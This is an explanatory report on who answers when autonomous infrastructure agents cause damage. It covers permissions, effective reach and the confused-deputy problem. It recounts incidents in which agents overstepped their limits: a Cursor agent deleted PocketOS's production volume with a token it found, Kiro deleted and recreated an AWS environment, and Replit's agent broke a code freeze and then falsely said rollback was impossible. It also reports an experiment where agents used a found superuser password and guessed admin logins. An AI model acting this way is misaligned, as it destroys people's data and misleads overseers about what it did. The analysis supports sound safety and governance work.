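# Who answers when an autonomous infrastructure agent with limited permissions causes damage: users, orchestrators and agent identities

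## Infrastructure agents, their permissions and the parties around them

An infrastructure agent is an AI system that operates servers, storage, databases or software deployments by calling tools, without a person choosing each step. Most companies rent this infrastructure from a cloud provider, and the engineers who maintain it spend much of their time reading logs, diagnosing failures and making small repairs. Agents have begun to do some of this work. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one called Ops Agent (until recently DevOps Agent), and says on its sales page that a university used it to resolve a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours.

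An agent that can change a live system can also damage it. When one deletes data that a company needed, the person who typed the request, the colleagues who set the agent's permissions and the firms that made the software all played some part, and each can find a reason why somebody else should answer for it. Deciding who is responsible takes some knowledge of how an engineer's request can lead an agent to delete a disk.

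### From a request to a changed system

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a general pattern in which the software takes in instructions, gathers more context based on them, possibly many times, processes the results, possibly acts, and returns a response. A language model receives the request along with a list of tools, which are functions that the surrounding software can run. The model outputs a call to one of them, such as a function that lists every storage volume in the account. The software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops the loop.

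An engineer or an agent can manage a cloud system by writing a program, typing a command, editing a configuration file or clicking through a web page. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) explains that all four routes end in requests to the provider's API, the interface through which outside software operates the provider's systems. A "get" request retrieves information, while "post", "put" and "delete" requests create, update and destroy resources. Each request carries a credential, a secret such as an API token that the system accepts as proof of the right to act. The provider's access-control system checks what the holder of that credential may do and allows or refuses the request. An agent's granted permission is the set of operations that somebody has configured this system to let it perform.

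Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of the field, put the loop into symbols. At step $t$ the agent makes a decision $d_t$, which may be a query, a test, an action, a handover to a person or a stop. The decision depends on everything observed so far, the current guesses about what is wrong, a map of which components rely on which, stored knowledge, the available tools and the permissions. If the decision is an action $a_t$, it has to satisfy

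$$a_t \in A_t^{\text{allowed}},$$

where $A_t^{\text{allowed}}$ is the set of actions the agent may take without a new human decision. Further observation can improve the guesses, but it cannot relax the permissions.

That condition does not include the user's wishes. Whether an action belongs to the allowed set depends on how somebody configured the system, perhaps months before the request. The allowed set is separate from the intended scope, which is what the principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts) meant to authorise, whether stated or implied. An agent can finish its task and still go outside this scope along the way, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) note about agents in general in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*.

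### Why agents read widely and write narrowly

The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent into service and decides what access it gets. AWS and Microsoft advise deployers to give an agent broad read access but limited permission to make changes.

The argument for giving an agent broad read access is that faults in a large system often appear far from their source. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a new release of a payment service that keeps using memory without releasing it. The service stalls, payments slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Anyone who could see only the checkout service would find many retries but not their cause. AWS tells deployers to include the networks, databases, logs and access records that an application depends on in what the agent can see, and warns that an agent with too narrow a view may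 miss causes outside it. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, a guide to its Azure SRE Agent, suggests granting read access across a whole subscription (Azure's container for a customer's resources) when the agent has several groups of resources to watch. For write access, it recommends granting permission separately for each group.

Security engineers have long had a rule, called least privilege, that a program should get only the permissions its task requires. Booth and colleagues say it is an open question how to apply this rule to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Agents are usually given broad read access, since an unnecessary query rarely does much harm.

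Damage comes from the changes an agent makes. For investigations, AWS advises granting read-only permissions and avoiding any that let the agent modify or delete resources. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 research systems built on language models and found that 14 only give advice, six investigate without changing anything, and two make changes by themselves within set limits. Of those two, Nissist was studied with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and STRATUS ran on test systems. Neither has been evaluated in a controlled comparison in production. Other designs use separate components for investigating and making changes. In *AOI* (2026), one agent runs read-only commands, another makes changes behind a gate, and a coordinator directs both.

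AWS's commercial agent gained the ability to change a customer's infrastructure on 25 August 2026. Before then, it could open support tickets but not make changes. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the new feature within days of its release. The ready-made role that AWS supplies permits almost everything outside identity and account management, but it only sets the agent's maximum permissions. A person has to approve each change, and the credentials issued for that change cover only the approved operation. Takayama removed a firewall rule that a database needed and asked the agent to restore it. The agent could not, because AWS had not included that operation in its list of supported actions. The agent was able to repair a network route, which was a supported action, after a single approval. According to the AWS documentation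 that Takayama quotes, the agent will refuse to delete resources such as a server or a database table, even if its role permits the deletion and a person has approved it.

Many agents run under looser arrangements. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than it intended because redesigning the role would take time. Broad read access is also a risk in itself, since an agent may find other people's credentials. Its effective reach (everything it can actually change) may then exceed what anyone granted it.

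### The parties

Seven parties recur in disputes over what an agent did.

| Party | Role | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person whose request starts the work | The wording of the request |
| Deployer | The organisation that puts the agent into service | The agent's permissions, and whether it must ask before acting |
| Orchestrator | Software, often itself an AI agent, that splits a request into tasks and hands them to other agents | The instructions each of those agents receives |
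| Subagent | An agent that receives its task from an orchestrator and not from the user | The tool calls |
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | How the model tends to handle a vague request or a risky step |
| Maker of the agent product | The company that built the software around the model | The tools on offer, the built-in refusals, the agent's own log |
| Infrastructure provider | The company that runs the servers and storage | The access-control system and the means of undoing a deletion |

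The orchestrator and the subagent are programs and cannot pay for damage. They matter because they stand between the user and the action that causes it. In AWS's product, a lead agent draws up a plan and hands tasks to specialised subagents. According to AWS, each subagent starts with an empty context and reports a condensed result. The subagent therefore works from whatever the lead agent passed on, which may not include the user's original words. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls such a sequence a delegation chain. Delegation here means passing on part of one's authority, with a record of who gave it and who used it.

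One party can appear in several rows of the table. AWS is both the infrastructure provider and the maker of Ops Agent, and a firm that builds an agent for itself is both maker and deployer. In a two-person start-up, the user may well have set the agent's permissions too. The deployer's row also covers several choices. Microsoft's *User roles* separates what users may do with the agent, whether the agent asks before acting and what it can access, and an administrator sets each of these in a different place.

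Vendors divide responsibility among these parties in their own ways. AWS takes responsibility for securing its operations agent's built-in tools and the infrastructure that runs the agent. It makes the customer responsible for limiting the agent's roles, controlling who may use it, and making sure that the data it reads comes from trusted sources.

### The mistagged volume

In an invented case, an engineer asks an orchestrator to free up disk space in staging by removing unused volumes (virtual disks). Staging is the company's environment for testing changes before they reach production, the system that customers use. The orchestrator passes the task to a storage subagent, which can read the company's whole cloud account but can delete only volumes tagged "staging". It doesn't need approval for each deletion. The company bought the agents from a vendor, which built them on another firm's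 model.

Months earlier, a colleague of the engineer mistakenly tagged a production volume "staging", and nobody noticed. AWS's storage service doesn't allow anyone to delete a volume while it is attached to a server, but on the day of the request this volume is unattached. The subagent lists the volumes, finds those with the "staging" tag and no server, and deletes them, including the production volume.

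The permission in this story is ordinary. AWS publishes a sample policy that allows someone to detach and delete volumes only if the volume's "Owner" tag is "Mary", and a deployer can substitute any other label. When a delete request arrives, the access-control system compares the volume's tag with the one in the policy. Here they match, so the system allows the deletion. It doesn't check what the volume holds or whether the tag is correct.

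The company cannot get the data back. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026) states that the contents of a deleted volume are gone unless the customer has kept a snapshot, and this company had none. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) announced that customers could recover deleted volumes if they had set a retention period beforehand, but the company had not set one. Even a retention rule might not have saved the data. Retention lasts seven days at most, and AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* shows that customers can choose by tag which volumes to retain. A rule protecting everything tagged "production" would have missed this volume because of the same wrong label.

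So the access system allowed the deletion, the words of the request seem to cover it, and nobody wanted it.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists real cases of such damage. In one, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when changes were supposed to stop. In another, a subagent got a folder path wrong and wiped a user's home directory.

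### Which process acted, who is accountable, who is liable

People who argue over a case like this usually ask who was responsible, but they often mean different things by the word. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* notes that "responsibility" can imply a moral expectation or refer to just a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and it distinguishes both from accountability and liability. An argument about the deleted volume is clearer when people make the same distinctions.

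Technically, the storage subagent acted, because its process sent the delete request. A log can show this if the subagent has an agent identity, a distinct and checkable name under which it receives access and appears in records. But Microsoft warns that logs may record which tool ran without showing who authorised the action, under what role, or whether it was within the intended scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a higher standard of being able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. This is close to attribution, which means establishing whose act or decision an outcome should be traced to. The subagent's name in a log is not enough for attribution, because the engineer, the colleague and whoever wrote the access policy all made decisions without which the volume would still exist.

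Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and to bear consequences for it. An organisation can assign it before anything goes wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends attaching it to roles such as system owner or approver, so that it does not depend wholly on finding one decisive actor afterwards. In the case of the volume, that might be the head of the storage team, who never saw the request or touched the tag. This guarantees that somebody has to explain the loss, but it does not show that this person could have prevented it. They might reasonably resent being held accountable if they had been refused the budget for snapshots. Without such an assignment, it can remain unclear who is accountable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's mail server at someone else's request, and asks who is responsible without trying to resolve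 the question.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a loss, and it depends more on law and contracts than on logs. AWS's *Agent guardrail controls*, written for the company's cost-management agent, states that customers are responsible for all actions taken through their use of the service. That term affects a dispute between vendor and customer, but the customer's own clients never agreed to it. The company that lost the volume might therefore owe its clients compensation and have no claim against the vendor, the engineer or the colleague. Or it might recover part of the loss from the vendor by arguing that a product should not permanently delete disks without a person's approval.

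## Three destructive actions and the rival accounts of who was at fault

The facts of real incidents are harder to agree on than those of the invented mistagged-volume case, because the people who describe them usually have a product or a reputation to defend. Three incidents have enough of a public record to compare: a deletion at a small software company called PocketOS, an outage inside AWS, and the Replit deletion during a code freeze. The PocketOS deletion is the most recent, but it comes first because both the customer and the cloud provider published long accounts of it.

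### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with the cloud provider Railway and programmed with Cursor, a tool whose agent can edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. On Friday 24 April 2026, that agent was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

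The agent ran into a credential mismatch and, by Crane's account, tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single web request containing the token, the volume's ID and the operation name, `volumeDelete`. Railway's API carried out the request, deleting the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

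In the mistagged-volume case, the engineer asked for deletions and the subagent used access that the company had given it. At PocketOS, nobody asked for a deletion, and the agent used a token that Crane had created for another purpose.

The backups appeared to be gone too. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

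Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and that Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both men said the recovery took 30 minutes from the time Cooper got involved, which was evidently some time after the first exchange on X.

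The data still existed. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site for every customer, including those who have not set up their own. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, so Crane's claim that all the volume's backups had been lost was understandable but mistaken. His customers still spent a weekend without their records.

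#### The token

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, and thinks Railway's failures are arguably worse. His main complaint is about the token, which he had created to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of his services) through Railway's command-line tool. He got no warning that it could also delete production volumes, and he says he would never have stored it if he had known. He also claims that Railway offered no way to limit a token, so that every token was "effectively root" (able to do anything).

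Abdelwahab disputes that last claim. Railway had tokens that covered a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, and a customer could limit a project token to one environment, such as staging. Outside applications had a separate arrangement in which the user approves particular permissions. The token in Crane's file was an account token, the broadest kind. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token creation process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

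The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, provides a check on both accounts because its writer went through the process of creating a token. Railway set a token's scope based on where in the product the customer created it. Customers could not choose which operations to allow, and even the narrowest token could do anything within its environment.

So Railway did have narrower tokens, but apparently none that let the holder change domains without also letting them delete volumes. If PocketOS needed to change domains in production, as the Daily WTF writer assumes, even the narrowest suitable token would have allowed the agent to delete the production database. A project token would have protected the company's other projects, but to protect this database PocketOS would have had to keep the token away from the agent.

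Cooper's statement to ABC News, which Leib quotes, describes a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions. That wording implies that the customer chose to give the agent this access. PocketOS did create the token and leave it where the agent could read it, but according to Crane, nobody gave it to the agent.

#### The missing undo

Users who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Cooper called the API route a "legacy endpoint", an older entry point that lacked the delay.

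Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email. The Daily WTF writer is sceptical, because most cloud providers' APIs have no such step. These APIs accept a valid credential as enough evidence that the caller intends the request, and leave customers to limit what their credentials permit and keep them secret. Abdelwahab similarly says Railway's API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from an automated deployment script.

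This is a reasonable defence of an API that doesn't ask for confirmation, but a weaker one of Railway's, since Railway had already decided that dashboard users needed time to undo a deletion. The company soon extended the same protection to API users. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced a 48-hour delay for volume deletions, on the ground that a single command shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups.

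Railway's other remedies were less complete. Abdelwahab promised only that the company would review how it presents the choice of token. He also pointed to Guardrails, a feature that lets administrators block other team members from taking certain actions. At the time it covered two actions, both related to exposing services to the public internet, so it would not have prevented a deletion.

Railway also encourages customers to connect their agents through its MCP server, which offers AI tools a fixed list of operations and uses short-lived tokens. Crane objects that Railway was promoting this server the day before the incident, and says it uses the same permission model that failed in the incident. Abdelwahab replies that the fixed list makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That may be true of an agent that uses only the server, but the PocketOS agent sent its own request with a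 token it had found on disk, and offering the server does not prevent an agent from doing that.

#### Cursor, Anthropic and PocketOS itself

Crane argues that Cursor advertised protection it didn't deliver. He quotes its documentation, which says "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands that might destroy a production environment, and he says PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project settings. He expects vendors to say he should have used a better model, and answers that he was already paying for Anthropic's flagship.

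The Daily WTF writer thinks Cursor promised less than that. On this reading, the only guardrail when an agent uses another company's tools is that a person must approve each action, and the customer can switch that off. The writer assumes PocketOS had done so. Crane doesn't say how he had configured Cursor, and the agent sent its request as an ordinary command, not through Railway's MCP server. It is therefore unclear whether someone at PocketOS had allowed the agent to run such commands without asking or Cursor's protection failed, and Cursor's share of the fault depends heavily on which of these happened.

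Crane also cites a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, but a model can write such a text from the rules in its input, regardless of what caused the deletion. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic gave its own account in the first days. Tom's Hardware noted in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that it had seen no statement from either company.

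Crane accepted some of the blame. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he wrote in a reply that PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes. But he compared himself to a driver who pays for airbags and finds out in a crash that the car has none. The comparison fits Cursor's guardrails, if they were on and did nothing, but it fits Railway's backups less well because the documentation stated that deleting a volume would also delete its backups. Crane says this warning was buried.

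The Daily WTF writer also faults PocketOS for not reading the documentation for its backups, not protecting its keys and not keeping recent copies with a second provider. The writer doesn't excuse the vendors, and argues that a disaster like this is never the fault of one person or one tool.

Even a neutral record has to categorize the parties. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists PocketOS as both the deployer and a harmed party, and Cursor, its parent company Anysphere, and Anthropic as developers. It lists Railway's API only as an "implicated system". A reader might not guess from these labels that Railway was the company that changed its product afterwards.

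### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

The AWS incident did much less harm, and the public knows less about it. Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025, sells to customers and uses itself. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said that in mid-December engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that it had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A system that customers use to examine their AWS spending was then interrupted for 13 hours.

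Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources described exactly what the engineers had asked Kiro to do, so it is hard to judge whether the deletion was within the intended scope. Rebuilding an environment is sometimes a sensible repair, and an engineer might have approved it for a test system.

The employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Such a change normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved had not required it.

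Amazon disputed the report twice, first in its replies to the newspaper and then in a public rebuttal. Amazon and the newspaper disagree about how large the event was, what caused it, and whether there was a second one.

Amazon calls the interruption brief and "extremely limited". It affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 regions, in mainland China, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. In its rebuttal, Amazon neither gives a duration nor denies the 13 hours. The two descriptions are compatible, since a spending report can be unavailable in one region for half a day without many people minding. Neither side mentions any lost data.

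The accounts of a second event are harder to reconcile. Rosner-Uddin reported that AWS had suffered at least two outages involving its AI tools. A senior AWS employee described "at least two production outages", and three employees said an older assistant, Amazon Q Developer, was involved in the earlier one. Amazon told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

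Those statements look contradictory, but a spokesperson later gave GeekWire an explanation that could reconcile them, saying that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside the AWS business. Amazon therefore denies only that the second incident happened at AWS. The senior employee's remark contradicts that denial, and nobody has published a document that would settle the matter.

The disagreement about cause matters most for deciding who was responsible. Amazon says the December outage was "user error, not AI error". By its account, somebody had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and AI was involved only by coincidence. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It called this "a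 user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

The misconfigured role explains why the system allowed the deletion, but not why Kiro deleted the environment. It is also unclear whether an engineer with the same permissions would have done so. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but Kiro's decision is still relevant.

Amazon's explanation is also incomplete. Approval and access are usually separate settings, so an engineer's overly broad role does not by itself explain why Kiro went ahead. Perhaps the engineer approved the step without much thought, in which case "user error" would be a fair description. Or perhaps somebody had turned off the requests for authorisation. Whether the description is fair would then depend on who was allowed to change that setting and what Amazon had told its engineers about it.

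Amazon's remedies included staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production. Peer review would catch a person's bad plan as well as an agent's, so it fits Amazon's account. It also fits the employees' complaint that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". The senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", which blames the people who set the working practices as much as the engineer.

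Amazon built the agent, deployed it, ran the infrastructure and employed the user. Calling the outage a user error therefore keeps the blame inside the company but protects a product that Amazon sells. Some employees also had a motive to blame the agent, because they were unhappy about a target that 80% of developers should use AI for coding at least once a week.

A similar dispute followed within weeks over later outages. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had at first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone had removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents, according to CNBC. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was unrelated to AI. It said the company's systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

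### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared what Fortune (2025), drawing on his posts on X, calls a "code and action freeze", and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted his production database anyway. When he questioned it, its explanation was that it had run unauthorised commands after "panicking" at empty query results.

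The freeze was an instruction and evidently not a technical barrier, because the agent could still run commands that deleted live data. Lemkin had explicitly told the agent not to do this sort of thing. The other two cases are less clear on this point, because it is unknown whether PocketOS had approved the agent's commands in advance or what the AWS engineers asked for.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. The false statement is therefore a second fault, separate from the deletion, and would have been serious even if Lemkin had asked for the deletion himself.

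Vanlightly thinks an agent is poorly suited to repair its own damage, because the confusion that led to the mistake can also spoil the repair. He gives another example from the same month, in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and lost the files one by one as it tried to move them. When the user asked it to undo the change, it looked for the files in the folder that had never been created.

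Lemkin blamed the product. He accepted that Replit was a tool with flaws like any other, but asked how anyone could use it in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit did not dispute this. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible, and said the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. That separation should prevent an agent working on the development database from reaching live data, whether or not it follows the user's instructions.

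Masad may have found it easier to be forthcoming than Amazon or Railway did, because Replit supplied both the agent and the database, so there was no other vendor to blame, and the customer had given a clear order.

### Who blames whom

Similar reports continued into the second half of 2026. A Cursor user complained that work requested on one disk drive on 13 August had led to mass deletion on another drive.

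In all three incidents, the parties agree that an AI agent was involved. They disagree mostly about which of the conditions that allowed the damage should count as the fault.

| Incident | Who gives the account | Party blamed | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Crane, founder of PocketOS | Railway and Cursor, and to a lesser degree PocketOS | Railway gave no warning of the token's reach and no chance to undo the deletion; Cursor's guardrails did not stop the agent; PocketOS kept a production key on a computer |
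| PocketOS | Cooper, chief executive of Railway, quoted by Leib | The customer's agent, and in part Railway's old endpoint | The agent had a token with full permissions and called an endpoint without delayed deletion |
| PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway | The agent, and in part Railway | The agent took a step nobody had asked for; Railway made it too easy to create an overly broad token and had no undo in its API |
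| PocketOS | The Daily WTF | PocketOS as well as its vendors | PocketOS left a powerful key within the agent's reach and had no recent backup elsewhere |
| AWS | Employees quoted by Rosner-Uddin | The engineers, and by implication Amazon's working practices | The engineers let an agent act without intervention or a second approval, with foreseeable results |
| AWS | Amazon | The user | A misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected |
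| Replit | Lemkin, quoted by Fortune | Replit's product | The agent ignored an explicit freeze and deleted the database |
| Replit | Masad, chief executive of Replit | Replit | The product should have made the deletion impossible |

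## What the agent was permitted to do and what it could reach

An agent's effective reach, meaning everything it can change, is often wider than its granted permission. For example, the PocketOS agent deleted a production volume with a token that, according to Crane, nobody had given it.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) made this distinction for computer programs in general, using the terms "permission" and "authority". Suppose Alice may read a password file and send Bob messages, but Bob may not read the file. If she sends him copies of it, he learns its contents without breaking any of the system's rules. Bob has no permission to read the file, but he has the authority, and Miller and Shapiro argue that security depends on authority. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents by counting every operation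 an agent can bring about, directly or through a credential or tool it can reach.

### What an access check looks at

AWS's *Processing the request context* divides an access check into four parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the mistagged-volume case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whose credential came with the request | The storage subagent's role |
| Operation | What the request would do | Delete a volume |
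| Resource | What it would do it to | The production volume |
| Condition | Any further requirement in the policy | The volume's tag must be "staging" |

The system gathers these facts along with others, such as the time, the sender's network address and the tags on the resource, and compares them with every policy that applies. At least one policy must allow the request, and an explicit denial in any policy overrides that permission. In AWS's example, a policy lets members of department 123 create a particular storage bucket. A request from department 321 fails, and so does a request from department 123 to delete the bucket.

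None of these facts shows the purpose of the request. A company can come close by requiring the sender to have a certain "project" tag, but the tag shows which project the sender belongs to, not why it requested the deletion. If the engineer had inspected the production volume and asked for its deletion by name, the subagent would have sent the same request and the system would have responded the same way. Rashidi (2026) reviews 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and finds that several kinds of control, including lists of forbidden commands, share this limit because they check whether a type of action is permitted, but not whether anybody wants it now.

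A permission check can omit the purpose of the permission even when someone has recorded it. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. A policy correctly records the document and the recipient, but the system then issues the agent a credential for sending any mail. The mail service can correctly validate that credential and still deliver the summary to Bob.

### How a narrow grant becomes wide

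Data that an agent is allowed to read can contain a credential more powerful than its own. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested what agents do with such a credential. They gave small open-weight models restricted access to eight kinds of database and left the password of a superuser, an account with nearly unlimited rights, in an application table. Over 4,032 trials, the four main models came across the password in 106 trials and used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, the task was to add a currency field to the production orders, which the agent's own identity could not do. After the database rejected the change, the agent looked through the tables and made the change as superuser.

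The agents used the password in about a quarter of the trials in which they saw it, though mostly to do what the task asked. Two of the 24 uses ended in permanent data loss. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and the rate could be quite different for the agents that companies deploy. In the one task designed to test this behaviour, the main models never found the password in 288 trials, but in 127 of them they tried to log in under guessed administrator names. The databases rejected every guess, but they had no way to check whether a correct password belonged to the agent using it.

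A permitted operation can also do more than its name suggests. MongoDB's standard "readWrite" role includes permission to delete whole collections of data, and in ClickHouse, changing how long a table keeps its rows can immediately delete the older ones. Kaya and colleagues describe a February 2026 incident at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. A coding agent was moving the site's infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that records which resources it manages in a file. The file was out of date, and when the agent ran the command to destroy those resources, it also deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. AWS support still had an internal copy, and the data was restored from it the next day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends administering permission to delete snapshots separately, so that an agent cannot get it through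 its normal requests for more access.

Finally, the tags that define a permission may be wrong, as in the mistagged-volume case. AWS advises customers to protect the tags they use for access control. An agent that could edit tags and delete "staging" volumes could delete any volume in the account by first tagging it "staging". AWS also warns that one server might carry conflicting tags, such as "stack=production" and "Stack=test". Policy conditions ignore capitalization in tag names, and a condition on this tag will match only one of the two.

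### Calculating the reach

The effect of stored credentials can be worked out as a closure, meaning that one keeps adding to a set until there is nothing left to add. Let $G$ be the operations granted to the agent, including reads. For any set of operations $S$, let $K(S)$ be the credentials that the agent could read by using them, and let $P(c)$ be the operations that credential $c$ allows. Then

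$$S_0 = G, \qquad S_{n+1} = S_n \cup \bigcup_{c \in K(S_n)} P(c).$$

The calculation stops when a round adds nothing to the set. The write operations in the final set are the changes the agent can make with its own credential and any others it can find.

Suppose the company in the mistagged-volume case has 40 volumes, 12 of them tagged "staging", including the mistagged one. It also has 30 snapshots of other volumes. This example covers only deletions and ignores whether a server is using a volume.

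With no stored token, the agent can initially delete 12 volumes, 11 in staging and one in production. It can read the whole account but finds no credentials there, so its reach is still 12 after the first round.

Now suppose a colleague has left an account-wide token in a configuration file that the agent can read. The agent again starts with 12 volumes it can delete. The token lets it delete the other 28 volumes and all 30 snapshots, so the first round adds 58 and brings the total to 70. If the token leads to no further credentials, the second round adds nothing. If it also opens a password store containing the password to another account with 20 volumes, the second round brings the total to 90.

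The agent's policy is the same in every version and permits 12 deletions. An administrator who reviewed only the policy would miss the other 58 deletions the agent could make. The calculation also measures the risk of broad read access, since somebody may have left a token in any additional place the agent can read.

The result is an upper limit on what the agent can do by this route, not a prediction. Miller and Shapiro describe such limits as giving a reliable "no" or a "maybe". They also point out that these limits can sometimes be computed, contrary to a common belief. Some possible rules for passing on permissions make the question undecidable, but researchers have proved it decidable for at least three systems. In the example, the list of operations is fixed and each round can only add to the set, so the calculation has to end.

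Knowing what to put into the formula is harder. The formula leaves out side effects, wrong labels and correctly guessed passwords. Deployers may not know which credentials their tools have stored. Parkinson and colleagues treat a sound account of everything an agent can cause as an open research problem.

### The confused deputy

A program can do serious damage without finding anyone's password. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norman Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

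1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output.
2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write these to a file in SYSX called STAT. To make this possible, they gave it permission to write to files in that directory.
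3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy asks who was to blame and finds no easy answer. The compiler could not reject every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing only the name BILL would not have been enough, because SYSX held other sensitive files and might later hold more. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission.

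Hardy concludes that the compiler acted with authority from two sources. The user's authority was meant for the debugging output, and Tymshare's for the statistics, but the compiler had no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them. This blocked the attack, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some of those authorities had nothing to do with files.

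Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user would supply one for the output file. A user with no right to write to BILL could not supply a capability for doing so. Miller and Shapiro show the difference with two ordinary Unix commands. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two names to the copying program, which then needs the power to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open, so the program needs no other access.

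The storage subagent resembles Hardy's compiler if the engineer had no right to delete production volumes. In that case, the subagent acted on the engineer's request and used the company's broad grant to delete a volume the engineer could not have deleted alone. With capabilities, the engineer would have passed the subagent a reference to each unwanted volume, and could not have passed one to the production volume. But many engineers do have the right to delete production volumes, and one who chose the volumes by their tags would still have passed a reference to the production volume.

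An API token resembles a capability in that whoever holds it can use it. In Miller and Shapiro's model, however, reading data gives a program information and never access. A token stored as text breaks that rule, because anyone who reads it can use it. The closure calculation therefore has to search files for credentials.

### Does "allowed" mean "authorised"?

After a loss, a vendor or cloud provider may argue that the system allowed the action, so it was authorised. The argument needs three premises:

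1. The access system accepted the request.
2. Its settings express what the deployer meant to allow.
3. For this task, the principal authorised whatever the deployer meant to allow in general.

The system did accept the request to delete the mistagged volume. This shows only that the credential carried the necessary permission.

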